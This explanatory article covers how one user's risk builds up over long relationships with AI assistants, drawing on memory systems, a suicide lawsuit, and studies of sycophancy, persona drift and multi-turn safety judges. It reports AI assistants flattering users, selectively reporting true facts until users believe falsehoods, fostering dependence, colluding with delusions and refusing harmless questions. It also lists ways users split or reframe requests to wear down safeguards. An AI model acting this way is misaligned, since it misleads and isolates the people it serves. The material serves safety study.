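# Measuring how one user's risk builds up over a long relationship with an AI assistant

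## What is being measured when one user's risk is followed over time?

Following one user's risk over time means estimating how likely a particular harm has become, given all of the user's conversations with an AI assistant, and revising the estimate as that history grows. The harm may fall on the user, such as a suicide attempt, or on somebody else, whom the user might stalk, defraud or attack. An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers messages with text from a large language model. Many people use the same assistant for months, and the companies now design for this. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes the task as handling memory for hundreds of millions of users over several years.

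Interest in long histories comes partly from reported deaths. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites the suicides of two people who had used companion chatbots intensively for several weeks or months. These accounts cannot show that the chatbots caused the deaths, and the paper uses them to argue only that a whole conversation may reveal risks that a single reply does not.

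### One user over three months

Nora, an invented user, is a bookkeeper whose former business partner owes her money. On 2 March she asks an assistant to help her write to him. Her message and the assistant's reply make one *turn*. She asks for a firmer tone, then for something shorter, and closes the app after nine turns. This continuous conversation is a *session*. By the end of May she has had fifty sessions and about six hundred turns, which together make up her *relationship* with the assistant, whether or not she has any feelings about it.

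In March a user writes letters and sorts out a tax return with the assistant. In April she asks it on eight or nine evenings whether her partner's silence proves that he meant to cheat her from the start. She also mentions that she sleeps badly and has stopped going to choir. In May she asks when a certain gym opens, how to word a message from a new account, and which part of town a photograph shows, and each of these questions has innocent uses.

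The *trajectory* is the ordered record of all this, including whatever the assistant stored along the way. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the word more broadly to include changes in the user's experience and behaviour. They also caution that the user's interpretation of a reply, advice from other people and events outside the system all affect what happens next, and any log may omit all of them. Nora's log, for example, does not show whether her sister rings her every night.

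An evaluator can judge the gym question in two ways. *Message-level risk* is the risk judged from that one turn, with little or no history, and here it is close to zero. *Trajectory-level risk* is the chance of a named harm, judged from the whole history so far. The evaluator has to specify the harm, and also a period if anyone is to check the estimate. An example is the chance that Nora assaults her former partner within thirty days. The chance that she harms herself in the same thirty days is a separate estimate, made from the same record.

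### How an assistant carries the past forward

Talking to Nora does not normally change the language model. Training sets the model's internal parameters, called "weights", and Li and colleagues do not assume that an assistant learns new ones from each conversation. A conversation in March can therefore affect a reply in May only through text given to the model. The text a model can read at once when it writes a reply is its *context window*. Within a session, the window holds the earlier turns, up to its limit. These turns are separate from anything kept between sessions. According to Google's help page for Gemini, a user can switch off personalisation in the middle of a chat, which stops Gemini from drawing on past chats, but Gemini can still use the earlier parts of the current one.

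*Memory* is information that the assistant keeps from earlier sessions and feeds back into later ones. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of the harm that stored memories can do to replies, write out the simplest design. The memory of a user *u* is a set of short statements,

M_u = {m₁, …, m_n}.

When the user sends a question *q*, the software builds a prompt

p = [M_u ‖ q],

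where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The model then draws its reply *y* from the distribution f_θ(· | p), with θ standing for the weights. Nora's set might contain "has a dispute with a former business partner" and "sleeps badly", and both lines would then sit in front of a question about cheap flights.

Commercial products fill M_u in several ways. The oldest is to save individual facts. At its release in April 2024, ChatGPT's memory saved single items during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an explicit request to remember something. Another way is to summarize: a background process goes through many conversations and rewrites a running description of the user, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". Retrieval searches old chats for passages relevant to the current question and copies them into the context window.

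In late 2026 the main assistants combine these methods. ChatGPT has saved memories and a continually updated summary. It can also refer to past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, though according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* it does not search the history for every response. Claude saves individual topics during the chat and, on paid plans, searches past chats by retrieval (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). An older version, which rebuilds a summary every 24 hours, remains on some business plans. Gemini learns from past conversations and also keeps items that the user expressly asks it to remember (Oberoi, 2026, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*). Since November it has had an editable summary, organized under headings such as relationships and work. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out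 Gemini Memory summary*, found the summary running even on a free account outside the United States, beyond Google's stated limits.

Some of these design choices affect how risk can be measured. Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health by default, so an evaluator who read only its memory could miss Nora's insomnia, even if it remained in her chat logs. ChatGPT's newer system revises entries as time passes, for example by changing an upcoming trip to a past one. This keeps replies current, but the memory an evaluator reads in May may not be the one that shaped a reply in April, so a usable trajectory has to keep the old versions. Histories can also move between products. Google's *Make the switch* announced that a Gemini user can upload a whole chat history from another provider, so the user's history in Gemini can include conversations that Gemini took no part in.

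### Three things that can build up

The assistant's behaviour can change gradually over a conversation or a relationship, which is called *drift*. One worrying kind is drift towards *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. Memory can carry sycophancy from one session to the next. Pulipaka and colleagues define a memory-induced form, in which a stored belief or attribute of the user biases the answer to a question that should have a neutral one. They distinguish this from cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life wrongly affects a reply about another. An example of leakage is Nora asking how to choose an accountant and getting a warning about betrayal.

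The user's beliefs or condition can change too. Nora may grow more certain that her partner cheated her, more isolated, or less willing to decide anything without asking first. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) adopts the term "harm creep" for harms that emerge gradually as a relationship with a chatbot intensifies, and cites earlier work on dependence and on delusional beliefs that strengthen with repeated sycophantic replies. There is some evidence from people as well as from models. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and others, in which repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. The result holds for the response styles and population in that study, which was much shorter than three months.

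Information can pile up even if neither Nora nor the assistant changes. Details that a person gives for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. Nora's letters, sleep and choir together give a fairly intimate picture of her, which is a privacy risk if the provider or an intruder misuses it. The gym's opening hours, the photograph and the new account concern her former partner, and together they might help her find him and get close to him against his will.

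These quantities need separate measurements. Li and colleagues stress that repeated endorsement by the assistant is a fact about the system, more frequent advice-seeking is a fact about use, and lower satisfaction with other people is an outcome that someone has to report. They propose, as a mechanism to test, that these processes could reinforce one another. Agreeable replies could bring the user back, the user could then disclose more, and those disclosures could make exploitative influence possible. They say the studies they cite do not establish the full loop.

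The distinction between risk to the user and risk to others applies to all of the above. A person at risk of suicide is the one writing the messages, and may want help. The possible victim of an attack is usually not in the conversation and cannot correct what the user writes about them, while the user may have a reason to hide the plan. The same history can raise both risks, as Nora's does, or only one. A single "danger" score would combine two risks that require different evidence and, very likely, different responses. Developers already test for both. In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and for mental health. In its later overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports safer behaviour on requests for help with planning violent attacks, and in severe scenarios where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

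### The usual test and what it measures well

Most safety testing scores single replies, a much smaller unit than a relationship. A tester collects prompts under headings such as self-harm or extremism, and the model replies to each. A *judge*, either a person or another language model, labels each reply as acceptable or not. The pass rate is the share of replies labeled acceptable.

In OpenAI's version, language models judge whether a reply is "not_unsafe", meaning free of content that the company's policies forbid. In OpenAI's August 2026 figures, the self-harm pass rate rose from 0.846 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.934 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop from 154 failures per thousand test conversations to 66. The newer model did worse on extremism, scoring 0.906 against 0.943. These numbers don't give the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI builds the test from cases that its earlier models handled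 badly. Readers also can't safely compare them with figures from older reports, since the policies, judges and test sets change between editions.

Within those limits, the method works well. It has a clear target, other people can repeat it, and it allows a fair comparison of two models on the same prompts. When a reply fails, an engineer can examine it and try to fix the cause. Testers can also add harmless requests and count the refusals, to catch a model that looks safe only because it refuses everything. The method provides the right sort of evidence about whether a model will give dangerous instructions when someone asks for them outright.

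Results from longer tests do not always move with single-message results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless replies to single messages than for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In multi-turn testing, the new model improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A developer with only the single-message result would have missed these changes. Adding turns is also not enough to make a test measure a user's history. Li and colleagues point out that a sample may contain several turns while the judge labels only the last answer. Even if all six hundred of Nora's turns passed, the tester would have learned something about the individual replies but rather little about how Nora's risk changed over time.

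### Accumulative risk and trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues use "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of a person's interactions with AI. Nora's case can illustrate each one. She hears the same reassurance on nine evenings. The assistant asks for personal details after she has learned to trust it, when she is more willing to give them. A mistaken assumption from March stays in memory until May. Her next question partly reflects the assistant's last reply, and that question shapes the assistant's next reply.

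The safety question is whether an interaction's trajectory creates or increases the likelihood of a specified adverse outcome, and, in their words, "not whether an interaction is long." Twenty turns in one bad week may add a lot of risk of violence or self-harm, while six hundred turns about spreadsheets may add none. Accumulated risk also isn't the sum of small failures, because the same exchanges in a different order may have different consequences, and a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. Trajectory-level risk can therefore go down as well as up.

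From this they argue that people who assess AI safety underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because they give priority to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. It rules out the common inference that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in the sample. They give three reasons for this neglect. A gradual loss of confidence is harder to inspect than a bad answer. Causes are hard to separate, since a user who becomes isolated may be reacting to the assistant, turning to it because of the isolation, or both. And to measure change in a person, a researcher has to choose an outcome, a baseline and a duration, whereas a test of outputs often has a target that is already defined.

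The paper is a position paper, and much of its case rests on an analogy with social media, which it treats as a source of hypotheses. It does not show how common or how large accumulative harms are, but I think it shows convincingly that use of an assistant cannot be assumed safe just because its replies are safe.

Their argument also gives reason not to treat every change in a user as damage. Repetition can strengthen learning, and people often ask for advice because they want to change what they believe or do. Li and colleagues cite research in which using AI companions over a week momentarily reduced loneliness. If Nora wrote to the assistant every night in April and slept better for it, her heavy use would be a benefit. An evaluator therefore has to name the adverse outcome before looking at the history, and then examine how that outcome relates to use of the assistant.

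The second step is difficult. Li and colleagues describe a four-week randomised study by Fang and others that compared different modes of interaction and types of conversation with a chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so the study cannot show whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes or whether people who were already doing badly used the chatbot more.

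## Why can every message pass a safety check while the relationship becomes dangerous?

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely each message is to contain harmful material, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI could have checked whole conversations for signs of a crisis, and that its systems never stopped a conversation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

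The family alleges that the software flagged many individual messages but nobody acted on how many there were. A rise from three flags a week to twenty shows up only when someone compares the weeks. The family also alleges that the exchange eventually passed 650 messages a day. At that pace, twenty flagged messages in a week would be fewer than one in two hundred, and a reviewer who read fifty messages at random would miss all of them about four times in five. According to the complaint, the software also missed a photograph that Adam sent on the day he died, scoring it 0% for self-harm, although the family argues that months of earlier conversation made its meaning plain.

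OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In November 2025, its lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They also said he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it that people he turned to for help ignored him. The company also argues that he broke its terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the company's filing "disturbing".

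Like the flags, the hundred referrals are a count of single messages. Each referral would probably pass a test of single replies, because such a test gives credit for sending a suicidal person to a crisis line. An evaluator would have to look at the trajectory to judge whether the hundredth referral was an adequate reply to someone who had already received ninety-nine.

The case is still open. In February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with eleven similar suits, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused all of them until a judge was assigned. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that the stricter law on defective products does not apply to ChatGPT because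 it is a service. There is no reported ruling on the claims themselves and no reported trial date.

### A danger that no single turn contains

In the Raine case, as alleged, many single messages set off the detector. A harder case is one where none does. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this "conversational risk accumulation" and define it formally. A session S is a sequence of turns t₁, …, tₙ. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole violates some policy, for example on harmful instructions or privacy, and 0 otherwise. A turn-level score g(tᵢ), between 0 and 1, uses the current turn alone, and a history-reading score G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) also uses every turn before it. The session shows accumulated risk if

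y(S) = 1,

maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ,

maxᵢ G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ for some G,

where τ and θ are the alarm thresholds for turns and for sessions. In words, the session is harmful, its worst turn still looks safe when read alone, and a score that reads the history would have crossed its own threshold.

Suppose a turn-level scorer rates Nora's three questions in May, giving 0.02 to the gym's opening hours, 0.03 to the message from a new account and 0.04 to the photograph, with τ set at 0.5. The highest score is 0.04 and the sum is 0.09, both below τ. No calculation on these three scores can reveal the danger, because they don't record that all three questions are about the same man. A history score therefore has to use the messages themselves, or at least a record of whom they are about. Mishra and colleagues define the problem for one session, while Nora asked on different evenings. The formulas don't require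 a single session, though, so S can also stand for a whole relationship, provided that G has access to the earlier sessions.

The definition depends on the scorer, because a better g or a lower τ would flag a turn in the same conversation and make it an ordinary case of detection. The third condition also means little unless G stays below θ on harmless conversations, since a function that returned 1 for every conversation would satisfy it. Mishra and colleagues handle this in practice by setting θ on a mixture of harmful sessions and harmless ones with the same topics and number of turns, and they use that mixture for the detectors they build on the definition.

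They list five ways the risk can accumulate. A user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts (fragmentation), or reframe it repeatedly until the refusals soften (behavioral conditioning). Harmless facts about a person can together identify them (aggregation leakage), which fits Nora's questions in May. The purpose of a conversation can shift gradually from harmless to harmful (intent drift). Misleading text that a user places early in the history can shape later replies (context poisoning). They offer the list as a starting point and have not yet shown that the types are mutually exclusive or that different people would sort conversations the same way.

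Most of these types describe a user trying to get something out of the assistant. Nora's repeated questions in April fit none of them well. If the assistant's reassurance broke no policy, then y(S) = 0 and the definition doesn't apply, however much her beliefs have changed. The Raine case also falls outside the definition, because 23 messages allegedly scored above 90%, so the second condition fails at any turn threshold of 90% or lower.

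### What a failure rate per turn leaves open

A developer might accept that some turns fail and rely on the failures being rare. Suppose that an assistant gives an unacceptable reply in 0.05% of turns, or one in two thousand. If every user faces the same rate p and failures are independent of one another, the chance that a user meets at least one in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 200 turns this gives 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ = 9.5%. It gives 26% at Nora's 600 turns and 95% at 6,000 turns, which a heavy user might reach in a year or two.

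Now suppose that 99% of users never encounter a failure, while the other 1% encounter failures in 5% of their turns. The average failure rate per turn is again 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%. Almost everyone in the 1% has encountered a failure by turn 200, since 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ is above 99.9%. The share of all users affected never exceeds 1%, however long they keep using the assistant.

| Turns per user | Same rate for everyone, independent failures | All failures among 1% of users | Union bound |
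|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 600 | 26% | 1.0% | 30% |
| 6,000 | 95% | 1.0% | no limit below 100% |

With 100,000 users and 200 turns each, both worlds contain 20 million turns and about 10,000 failures. In the first, about 9,500 people encounter a failure, and nearly all of them encounter only one or two. In the second, 1,000 people encounter ten each. Which is worse depends on the harm. If a single reply with dangerous instructions is enough to cause harm, the first world has more people at risk. If the harm needs repetition, as with a false belief that grows stronger each time the assistant confirms it, the second world is worse. A tester who draws turns at random will estimate a 0.05% failure rate in both worlds and cannot tell them apart, even with an unlimited sample. The tester also has to know which turns belong to the same user, and so needs real chat logs or something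 that imitates them.

The true share of affected users could also fall outside the range of these two examples. It is lowest if the same 0.05% of users are affected at every turn, and highest if the failures are spread across as many users as possible. An average failure rate of 0.05% per turn is therefore compatible with any share from 0.05% to 10% after 200 turns, and from 0.05% to 100% after 6,000 turns.

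The upper limit in each case comes from the union bound, a basic inequality of probability theory. If Aᵢ is the event that turn i fails, then

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

The bound holds even if failures are not independent, users differ, or turn 500 is less safe than turn 5. A developer who wants at most one in a thousand users to meet a failure within 6,000 turns can therefore guarantee it by keeping the average rate below 0.001 / 6,000, or one failure in six million turns. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 18 million independent test turns, even if none of them failed.

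P(A₅₀₀) in the sum is the chance of failure at turn 500 of the histories that real users produce, which tests on isolated prompts don't measure. If safeguards weaken in long conversations, the failure rate on isolated prompts is too low, and so is the bound calculated from it. The sum also counts only turns that would be judged failures, so it misses conversations that become harmful through a series of acceptable turns.

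### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Nora's evenings in April raise the possibility that true and reasonable replies could push a user towards a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, February 2026) uses a small mathematical model to show that this can happen. The paper uses "delusional spiral" to mean growing confidence in something false over the course of a conversation. It cites a count of almost 300 reported cases in which people came to hold outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with chatbots. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, so careless thinking cannot explain the outcome.

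Nora's question fits the model. Let H = 1 if her former partner dealt with her honestly and H = 0 if he meant to cheat her, and suppose that he was honest. She starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. Nora voices an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that he cheated, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
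3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability 1 − π it is impartial and reports one of the two at random, truthfully. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whatever report most strengthens the view Nora has just voiced, whether or not the report is true.
4. Nora updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

In the fourth step, a report that points to cheating multiplies her odds that he cheated by 1.5, because such a report is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if he cheated as if he did not. A report that points to honesty divides her odds by 1.5. If n₀ reports have pointed to cheating and n₁ to honesty, her odds that he cheated are 1.5 raised to the power n₀ − n₁. One report that points to cheating takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes at least 99%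 sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds, which happens here if reports that point to cheating outnumber those that point to honesty by twelve.

With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens. The reports favour the truth by 60 to 40, so the chance that the false side ever leads by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A sycophantic report always agrees with what Nora just said. She treats it as fresh evidence, becomes surer, voices the same view more often and gets more agreement. When π = 1, the reports contain no information about her partner, and she ends up certain of one answer or the other depending on chance and her first remarks. The rate of catastrophic spirals is then 50%.

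Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The rate of spirals rose with π, and even at π = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. To separate the effect of agreement from that of plain error, they also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π above 0. They use 50–70% as a rough figure for real systems, based on a 2025 test of leading models by Fanous and others.

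They then barred the chatbot from lying, so it could only choose which of its two true facts to report. This lowered the rate of spirals, but the rate still rose with π and was again significantly higher at π = 0.1. Spirals persisted because choosing between facts lets a sycophantic chatbot support Nora's false view more often. When she voices that view, an impartial chatbot reports a fact in its favour 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant does so 64% of the time, because it fails only when both facts point to honesty (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%). If the chatbot is always sycophantic, then once she is more than about 71% sure that he cheated, its next report is more likely to strengthen her belief than to weaken it. Her chance of ever becoming 99% sure works out at about 15%, compared with 0.8% with the impartial chatbot.

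Every reply in that conversation is true and relevant, so a fact-checker would pass each one, and an impartial chatbot might have sent any of them. The problem is that the facts Nora hears depend on what she says, and this pattern is visible only across many replies.

Chandra and colleagues also tried warning the user. Their informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic chatbot selects its reports, and she estimates π from the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards, where the flattery is regular enough for her to notice. The truthful sycophant did more damage to this user than the lying one, probably because selected truths are harder to detect than inventions.

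How much of this carries over to real people depends mostly on what the user is assumed to believe about her source. The high rates, up to 50%, all belong to the uninformed user, who is an ideal Bayesian only in the sense that she reasons correctly from a false picture of her source. A reasoner who starts at even odds and has a correct model of her source will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the possibilities she allowed for. The informed user has such a model, so her rate can exceed 1% at some levels of sycophancy but not on average across them. The paper's model is therefore strong evidence that logical skill does not protect someone who mistakes agreement for independent evidence. The effect on the informed user is real but small, though Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase still matters when a billion people use chatbots.

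The user in the model also has no other source of information. A sister who rang every night with an independent opinion would pull Nora back towards the truth, because her reports would not echo Nora's own. The 50% starting point also affects the results. Chandra and colleagues found that a user who begins with more confidence in the truth spirals less often, although the differences between the chatbots remain. The rates should therefore be lower for beliefs that most people find absurd at first.

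The simulation probably also makes the truthful chatbot look safer than it would be, because it gives the chatbot only two facts to choose from, a number picked for convenience. With five facts, the chance that at least one supports Nora's false view is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and with ten it is above 99%. A real assistant knows thousands of facts about most subjects, so a truthful sycophant can agree with an uninformed user nearly as reliably as one that lies.

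Finally, the model covers belief about a single yes-or-no question. It leaves out the withdrawal from other people and long hours of use often seen in reported cases, and it cannot represent illness.

### Would a judge that reads everything close the gap?

If judging each turn alone misses the danger, a developer could give the judge the full history each time and still score replies one at a time, as usual. The formal definition partly supports this approach, since a judge that reads the full history is one version of G.

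Mishra and colleagues tested three general-purpose judges on artificial sessions of eight user turns each. Half the sessions were harmful, and the other half were harmless sessions on matching topics. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, which read the full transcript, and two small safety models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. All three scored close to 1.0 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Since the sessions were equally long, the judges could not have succeeded by counting turns. All three models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so a current one should do at least as well.

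Eight turns is far fewer than six hundred, though, and a language model produced the sessions by paraphrasing a limited set of templates. On a separate set of sessions with attacks written by people, each three user turns long, Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. A near-perfect score on artificial sessions therefore doesn't guarantee a similar score on real ones, even when they are shorter.

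The computation needed also grows quickly. A judge that rereads the whole history at every turn has processed n(n + 1)/2 turns by turn n. That is about 180,000 for Nora's six hundred turns and about 18 million for a user with 6,000 turns. A provider can run the judge less often or give it a summary, but a summary may leave out the new account or the photograph, which looked trivial when Nora mentioned them.

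What a judge is asked matters as much as how much text it sees. A judge that sees the complete history but is asked only whether the latest reply is acceptable may approve a referral to a crisis line both the first time and the hundredth. If it is asked to estimate the risk across the whole relationship, the same history can lead to a different answer.

Selective truth is even harder to detect, because the transcript does not contain the facts that the assistant left out. If the assistant agrees with Nora forty times, it may be flattering her, or she may be right. A tester can find out by posing as a user with the opposite view, asking the same questions and comparing the replies, but Nora's own conversations don't include that comparison. The informed user described by Chandra and colleagues is close to an ideal judge. She takes every reply into account and knows exactly how the chatbot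 selects what it reports, yet in rare cases she still becomes certain of something false. This suggests that a judge who read the full history and correctly understood the assistant would catch most of what checks on single messages miss.

A score also needs a rule for when somebody must act on it. In the Raine case, the family alleges that OpenAI's software had already produced 377 warnings. A better judge might have given the last photograph a high score instead of 0%, but without a rule for how many warnings in a week should raise an alarm, that score would only have added one more warning.

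## Do an assistant's safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer?

OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which the company published in the month that Adam Raine's parents sued it, says that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

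The admission is believable because it ran against OpenAI's interest, but it includes no failure rate, number of turns or model name. OpenAI later reported over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, and announced further gains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Neither source gives reliability turn by turn, so they don't show whether the safeguards weaken steadily, weaken early and then hold, or fail only in certain conversations.

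A tester needs to know whether the failure rate levels off early or keeps climbing. Suppose that 0.05% of replies fail at the start of a 200-turn session. If the rate doubles to 0.1% after the fifth turn and stays there, a thousand sessions contain about 198 failures. If it climbs evenly to 0.5% by turn 200, they contain 550. A tester who stopped at turn ten would find a rate of 0.1% at that turn in the first case and 0.07% in the second, and would wrongly conclude that the first assistant was more dangerous.

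### Three proposed causes

One proposed cause is that instructions have less influence on the assistant as the conversation grows. A developer usually puts a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. A 500-token system prompt (a token is a word or part of one) makes up a third of the total text after 1,000 tokens of conversation and 0.5% after 100,000.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested how long such an instruction lasts. They used system prompts to have seven models play fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 turns. They then cut each dialogue off at ten points, from before the first turn to the end, and asked the same test questions, called *probes*, at each cut. Only the preceding history differs, so any change in the answers must come from it.

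As the dialogues went on, the replies came to resemble those of the same model with no character assigned. This happened faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character. Every dialogue fitted well within the model's context window, so the instruction to play the character was still in the model's input.

At the start of a dialogue, a model playing a character was more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same model without a character. As the dialogue went on and the character faded, it refused more often, and its refusal rate approached the ordinary model's. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, was asked about hurting someone while playing a vampire. At first it answered in character, but after 102 turns it refused. In the interview dialogues, the models also began to refuse more harmless questions.

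Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured the fading but not its cause, and they offer dilution as a plausible explanation. If they are right, dilution mainly threatens safeguards that exist only in a system prompt. As the prompt's influence fades, the model falls back on its training, which includes refusing harmful requests. Dilution alone therefore can't explain the weakening of trained behaviour that OpenAI described.

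A second proposed cause is that the assistant starts to treat the user's framing as fact. Nora might ask her usual question about her partner's silence one evening in April. Forty turns later, she writes "now that we know he cheated me" and asks what to do about it. An assistant that helps her with this has accepted that her partner's silence means he cheated her.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests this cause directly by comparing matched conversations in which the user's distress escalates, with and without a delusional framing. With the framing, fewer than 5% of turns from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 showed any collusion with the delusion. The share was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. Across all the models together, the framing also made intervention to protect the user more likely while distress was mild, raising the odds by 62%,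 but the effect reversed as distress grew. In the smaller open models, the framing suppressed intervention. A user's premises can clearly take over a conversation, but how often this happens depends heavily on the model.

The third proposal is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that every reply contains guesses about what the user wants, and that these guesses stay in the context and shape the next reply, so the current message has less and less influence. In Yao's invented example, an exhausted user keeps refusing to write a report, and the assistant treats each refusal as a reason to find a better way of persuading him. The paper is purely conceptual. The closest thing to a test is a study of how an assistant positions itself towards a user.

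### The lock-in experiment

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) scores each reply from 0 to 6 by where it directs the user for support. A reply that sends the user towards other people scores 0, a neutral one scores 3, and one that presents the assistant as the user's only support scores 6. Warmth doesn't affect the score. If Nora writes that she feels alone, "I'm here, and your sister would want to hear this tonight" gets a low score, and "I'm here, and nobody else understands you" gets a high one.

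The experiment has five steps:

1. A system prompt establishes one of two stances over several turns. One fosters dependence on the assistant, and the other keeps a boundary and points outward.
2. A generic system prompt replaces the first one. The conversation so far stays.
3. Both conversations continue with identical neutral messages from the user.
4. At chosen points, the experimenter clones the history, appends one fixed neutral probe to the copy and scores the reply.
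5. The experimenter discards the copy. The original conversation goes on as if nobody had asked, so the measurement can't influence what it measures.

The two conversations stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale after the system prompt was removed, which suggests that the stance didn't depend on the prompt still being there. The dependent stance kept 90–96% of its original shift, and the boundary-keeping one kept 63–77%. Chen found the effect in histories of up to 36 turns, but it levelled off by about six turns.

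Two manipulations of the conversation history show that the stance depends on which turns are in it. When Chen inserted turns that pushed against the stance and later deleted them, the stance returned to its earlier level. When those turns stayed in, it barely recovered, no matter how neutral the later messages were. Shuffling the turns that had established the stance made little difference.

Chen argues that this can't be explained by the model weighing whatever is in its context window, because a single assertion placed there lost about 80% of its effect with each turn. That conclusion seems too strong. A stance established over several turns appears in the text many times, and the replies written under the old system prompt remain after the prompt is removed. A model that only continues the pattern in its context could produce most of these results.

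On that reading, the experiment supports but doesn't prove the imitation hypothesis. Chen removed or shuffled the user's messages along with the assistant's replies, so the stance could have come from either. A cleaner test would keep every user message and replace only the replies.

Chen gave a generic assistant, without a special system prompt, the history of a conversation in which dependence had already developed. The assistant still kept 93% of the elevated score through the neutral messages that followed. When given conversations in which human supporters had referred people to others, it kept making referrals. The tendency to continue an earlier pattern can therefore also preserve a safeguard. If the assistant refers Nora to her sister in the first few turns, it will probably keep doing so.

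The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. These are open models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the main commercial assistants. The 60-point gap also depends on the set-up. In a separate comparison, the stance kept only 46% of its strength, compared with 58% for preferences the user had expressed and 78% for facts about the user. Human raters agreed on the scores only near the ends of the scale, where the two stances lay.

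An assistant can apparently become someone's only confidant and still pass a test of whether it gives safe advice. Chen ran an existing safety benchmark and introduced a third party whose interests conflicted with the user's. The share of safe answers fell from 91% to 86% for a DeepSeek model and from 100% to 99% for a Qwen model, but neither drop was statistically significant.

### Does drift fade by itself?

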